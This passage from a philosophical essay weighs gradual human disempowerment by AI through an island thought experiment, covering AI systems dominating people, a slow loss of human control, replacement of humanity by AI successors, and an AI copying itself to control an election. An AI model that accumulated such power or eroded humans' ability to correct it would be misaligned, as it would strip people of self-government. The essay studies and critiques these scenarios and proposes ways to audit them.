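Sparrow accepts that we might stay free if the AI's design made it unable to act against our interests. But he doubts that anyone could build such a system, and warns that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own idea of them.

One objection is that this argument proves too much, since a loving and all-powerful God would also dominate everybody. Perhaps some kinds of dependence are not so bad. But the islanders used to govern themselves, which gives them a reasonable objection to becoming dependent that someone who had always been dependent would not have.

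Equal standing is harder to apply here than in the case of the foreign governor. Mainlanders had a say over him and the islanders had none, but if no human controls the AI systems, nobody has more say over them than Rosa does. She may still be dominated if the systems act together as a single powerful agent. If they are thousands of separate programs, none of which could plan to take her house, her situation is more like living beside a volcano, which is dangerous but has no power over her in Pettit's sense.

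She has lost something in either case, and the interest in acting together explains the loss better. The islanders can still sing in choirs and run restaurants, but they no longer decide with one another how they will live. That is a serious loss for those who cared about deciding together, but a slight one for those who found politics a chore. A collectivist would say that the people as a group loses out even if every islander felt that way. This is hard to believe if the islanders could take the government back whenever they liked, and if they couldn't, individualists can object too.

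### One people loses its influence

Now suppose the island and the mainland both depend on AI systems that mainland companies own. The systems plan schools, railways and trade for both countries, and respond mainly to what mainlanders want. Each of the 99 million mainlanders gains 1 unit of well-being, and each of the million islanders loses 10. The total rises by 89 million, so someone who judges outcomes by total well-being should call this an improvement. It would be fairer for the mainlanders to share their gains, but on this view they have no reason to unless sharing raises the total.

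On the view that emphasises equal standing, sharing the gains wouldn't be enough, because mainlanders would still influence the systems in a way islanders can't. The mainland could answer that complaint by giving everybody an equal vote on what the systems should aim at. But mainlanders could still outvote the islanders on everything, as they could when the larger country made the islanders full citizens, and that is a loss if people have an interest in acting together.

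A collectivist can also say that the islanders have a complaint as a people. But the mainlanders are a people too, and their culture may be flourishing more than ever. A collectivist who adds up the good of different peoples could approve of the change as readily as someone who adds up the welfare of persons. To condemn it, she has to say that one people may not be used for another's benefit. So collectivists, like individualists, have to choose between adding up the good and recognizing rights that limit how it may be pursued.

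### A million sensible choices

In the next case, Rosa lets an AI system do her accounts, then manage her savings, then tell her how to vote. Her neighbours do the same, and each step saves them time. Thirty years later, no islander understands the budget well enough to change it, though nobody has taken anything from anyone.

Suppose a person who delegates in this way gains 10 units of welfare but makes the island's institutions slightly less responsive, so that each of the million islanders loses 0.00002 units. Rosa is better off if she delegates, but the islanders lose 20 units in total from her choice. If they all delegate, each of them gains 10 units and loses 20. If each person's loss from one islander's delegating were only 0.000005 units, everybody would end up 5 units better off. Someone who adds up welfare therefore needs to measure effects too small for anybody to notice in their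 own life.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, describes a similar difficulty, which she calls the egocentrism problem. People may let a company use their data in return for a service, without knowing or caring what this does to society. The company can also use what it learns from one person to target another who never agreed. In Smuha's view, consent can remove an individual's complaint while leaving everyone else unprotected.

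On the view that emphasises rights, it is hard to say who has wronged whom. Each islander agreed to delegate her own affairs, but none agreed to the combined result, just as a hundred villagers may each sell a field without agreeing to sell the village. Rosa's daughter has the clearest complaint. She grows up under arrangements she never accepted and can't undo, and she may think her parents' generation owed her a government she could change.

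The case looks different if the islanders debate for a year and vote to let AI systems run the island, with another vote every ten years that really can end the arrangement. They would be acting together whenever they voted, as they were when they kept a popular governor. A collectivist could say that they were exercising their self-determination as a people. In the original case they never made such a decision, and both views can object to that.

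### Successors with lives of their own

In the last case, human beings have fewer and fewer children, and AI systems with good lives gradually replace humanity. Value individualism does not by itself favour human beings, because it leaves open which beings count as individuals. If an AI system's life can go well or badly for it, an individualist has the same sort of reason to care about it as about a dog or a person.

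Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that utilitarians would be tempted to replace us with AI systems if that increased total welfare. He compares a billion people with joyful lives to 100 trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living. If a human life is worth 80 units and an AI system's life 0.001, the human total is 80 billion and the AI total is 100 billion.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this choice as a number, λ (lambda), in a measure of welfare. If λ is 0, what AI systems consume for themselves counts as waste, and if λ is 1, it counts as the welfare of a legitimate successor. Suppose the island produces 10,000 units a year, of which people consume 450 and AI systems consume the rest. If we measure welfare simply by consumption, it is 450 when λ is 0 and 10,000 when λ is 1. We can't determine which figure to use from economic statistics.

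We may never know for certain whether AI systems have welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this uncertainty "potentially ineliminable" and raises the concern that there may soon be millions of AI agents. Some respondents in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that having real goals or desires could be enough for welfare, even without subjective experience.

If we maximise expected welfare, being unsure whether AI systems have welfare does little to protect people. Suppose we could run 1,000 AI systems for the cost of supporting one person, and there is a 1% chance that their lives are as good as hers. Their expected welfare is ten times hers, so someone following this rule would replace her, even though there is a 99% chance that nobody would be left to enjoy anything. It seems more reasonable to distrust this calculation than to accept the replacement.

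A view based on rights and equal standing doesn't automatically favour humans either. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, which counts someone as a full and equal member of society if she has two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think current systems have these powers, or that future ones will develop them unless somebody deliberately designs them to.

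Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses. We could add sentience to Rawls's conditions, reject his conception, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept that they are persons and rethink what different kinds of persons owe one another. They tentatively prefer the last. Identical rights would be hard to justify because artificial persons would differ so much from us, for example in what it takes for them to go on existing. If one of them could copy itself two million times the night before an election, a vote for each copy would give it control of the island.

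The argument won't convince anyone who thinks a being must have something to lose before we can owe it anything for its own sake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that human dignity rests on our ability to reason and pursue our own vision of the good, rather than on qualities we share with shrimp. But newborn babies matter too, and they can't yet do these things. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue that a liberal state shouldn't make citizenship depend on a disputed theory of consciousness. This is a serious point, but letting unconscious systems outvote people would also mean taking a side in the dispute.

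*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) would avoid the dispute by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons. For example, when a ship's owner is out of reach, courts can seize the ship to pay for damage it has caused, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it was conscious. This approach may help judges deal with an AI system that has outlived its owner. But it can't settle whether we should welcome being replaced by AI systems, because once humans were gone, those systems would be the only community left to confer personhood and would presumably confer it on themselves.

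On the rights view, there may be no victim if nobody forces people out. The last generations could still lose a great deal, because they would have fewer and fewer people to do things with and nobody to carry on what they had started. They might mind less if AI systems joined in and continued the work. The 80,000 Hours guide mentions the possibility that humanity will one day gladly hand over to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants.

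Value collectivism seems the view most likely to favour humans, but a people can survive a complete change of membership. AI systems might join the island's community one by one, learn its language and jokes, and sit in its parliament. If the last human member died a century later, it wouldn't be obvious that the people had died with him. A collectivist can say that humanity matters rather than the island's people, as Frick's view might suggest, but she must then explain why it matters that the members are human.

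Hendrycks's own solution is to weight well-being by how closely an individual is connected to an existing community. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. The computer's bliss might raise total well-being, but the mayor holds office on behalf of a community, and the computer has had no part in that community's history.

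In a simple version of his formula, each piece of a community's shared knowledge and history has a fixed weight, which is divided among everyone who carries that piece. Each piece therefore contributes its weight times the average well-being of its carriers. If trillions of barely contented AI systems learnt the island's songs, they would lower this average, and the formula would count that as a loss. But if the AI systems were happier than the islanders, they would raise the average. So the formula protects a community well against miserable successors, but much less against very happy ones who have learnt its songs.

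### What an average leaves out

When the islanders lost their influence to the mainland, average well-being rose by 0.89 units, even though a million people each lost 10 units. We would find those losses if we looked at the island separately. Other losses would not show up even in a complete list of everyone's well-being. On the comfortable island, for instance, everyone is doing well, but their objections no longer change anything.

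To detect this, we have to test whether people can still change what institutions do. The island's parliament could reverse a few of the AI systems' decisions each year and record whether the ministries obeyed and how much each reversal cost. A hospital could try working for a day with a different system, or with none. Auditors could count how many people appeal against automated tax decisions, how many of them win and how long they wait. They would have to interpret a fall in appeals carefully, because people stop appealing both when they are satisfied and when they have given up.

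Measuring what AI systems can do isn't enough because, as Bales points out, they could gain a great deal of power without humans losing theirs. We also shouldn't rely on a single figure for human influence, since it might be as high under a human dictator as in a democracy. *Human empowerment in an AI society* distinguishes cases in which a few actors disempower everybody else from cases in which everyone is stuck with a result nobody wanted, such as an endless arms race. It also describes a future that human ideas and culture no longer help to shape.

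Shared goods also need their own measures. If we only asked the islanders how much they liked their own songs, we wouldn't discover that most of the songs were about the same sunset. Hendrycks discusses Nietzsche's "Last Men", who are safe, satisfied and interchangeable, and would presumably report high life satisfaction. We could check whether variety was declining by comparing people's songs, opinions and plans, but we would also need to ask whether they minded.

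Assessors should also consider the island's future residents, as Lyon's labour inspectors considered future workers. They might record how long it would take to train enough doctors, judges and tax inspectors to replace the AI systems. If that time rises from two years to thirty, the islanders have lost something even if no patient has noticed a difference.

### Society as a whole

Smuha thinks European law has a similar blind spot. Suppose an AI system in Rosa's tax office wrongly fines people with foreign surnames. Each person it fines suffers an individual harm. Smuha uses "collective harm" narrowly, for the sum of the harms to a group's members, in this case everyone the system has wrongly fined. The system may also cause a societal harm. If officials no longer understand the decisions they sign, nobody can properly hold them to account, which weakens the rule of law even for people the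 tax office has never written to.

Smuha describes societal harm as going "over and above the sum of individual interests", and refers to the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that society is an entity of its own kind. Her examples don't require value collectivism, though this description sounds like it. She says people share an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, whether or not a particular system has affected them. An individualist can say that the societal harm exceeds the harm to the people who were fined because it also reaches everyone else. Smuha also compares societal harm to pollution, which can harm people in other countries and in future generations.

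Smuha's practical proposals are useful on either view. People may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or may find the harm too small to be worth a lawsuit, as most users of the faulty tax website would. Drawing on environmental law, she recommends published impact assessments open to public comment, and independent monitoring of effects on things like the rule of law. She also suggests that anybody should be able to challenge certain public decisions about AI without proving that they were personally harmed.

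Smuha complained that the European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 was almost entirely about harm to individuals. For example, it banned certain manipulative systems only if they caused physical or psychological harm, and it assessed risky systems separately, without considering their combined effects.

The AI Act, which the EU later adopted, uses broader language to define systemic risk. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes risks to people's health, security and fundamental rights, as well as foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole". The Act's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, gives effects on democratic processes as one example and also refers to risks to "individuals, communities or societies".

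This partly answers Smuha's complaint, but the definition covers only risks specific to general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities. The system in Rosa's office may be a simple program that only checks tax returns, and a loss of control that builds up from thousands of such programs fits the definition badly. The Act's separate definition of a "serious incident" covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A parliament could lose its influence over forty years without any single event that looked like an incident.

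The phrase "society as a whole" doesn't commit the EU to value collectivism. A law can protect a reservoir as a whole because people drink from it. But the definition doesn't specify what makes an effect on society negative, and the four views have different implications for regulators. For example, a regulator who only added up welfare might find nothing wrong with the comfortable island.

### When a group's survival becomes an excuse

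Concern for a group can also lead people to deny its members AI they want. Suppose the council of a small language community bans an AI doctor that works only in the national language, because using it might speed the decline of the community's own language. Tomas, who has diabetes and lives three hours from the nearest clinic, wants to use it. If the council worries that older speakers will have fewer people to talk to, it has to weigh their loneliness against the danger to his health, and his claim seems much stronger. If it says only that the community must survive, it is asking him to take a risk that benefits no individual.

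Hendrycks's proposal could encourage this mistake. He writes that individuals have the most moral weight for a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it. Suppose a community's knowledge and history consist of 100 equal pieces. A storyteller is the only person who carries two of them, and she shares another ten with 999 other people. On the simple version of the formula, her weight is 2% plus a thousandth of 10%, or 2.01%. If Tomas is one of those 999 people and carries only the ten shared pieces, his weight is 0.01%, about 1/200 of hers. A refugee who arrived last week may have almost no weight.

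We can accept that a mayor should put her own city first without accepting that she should treat the storyteller's toothache as 200 times more important than Tomas's. She has promised to serve the city's residents, who include plumbers and newcomers as well as storytellers, so she would be failing at her job if she did.

Leaders may also invoke the group for their own reasons. A government that bans AI legal advice to protect the island's traditional way of settling disputes also makes it harder for citizens to challenge its officials. The ban is easier to defend if the islanders asked for it and can repeal it, and if the government can say which of them the ban protects.

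AI may even help a group to survive. Leibo and colleagues imagine a small community in which an AI "elder" preserves the history, language and traditions, and teaches the children for generations. Some of Tomas's neighbours might love the idea, and others might find it ghoulish. If the council wants to forbid such a teacher, it should be able to identify to the parents someone who would be worse off if the AI taught their children.
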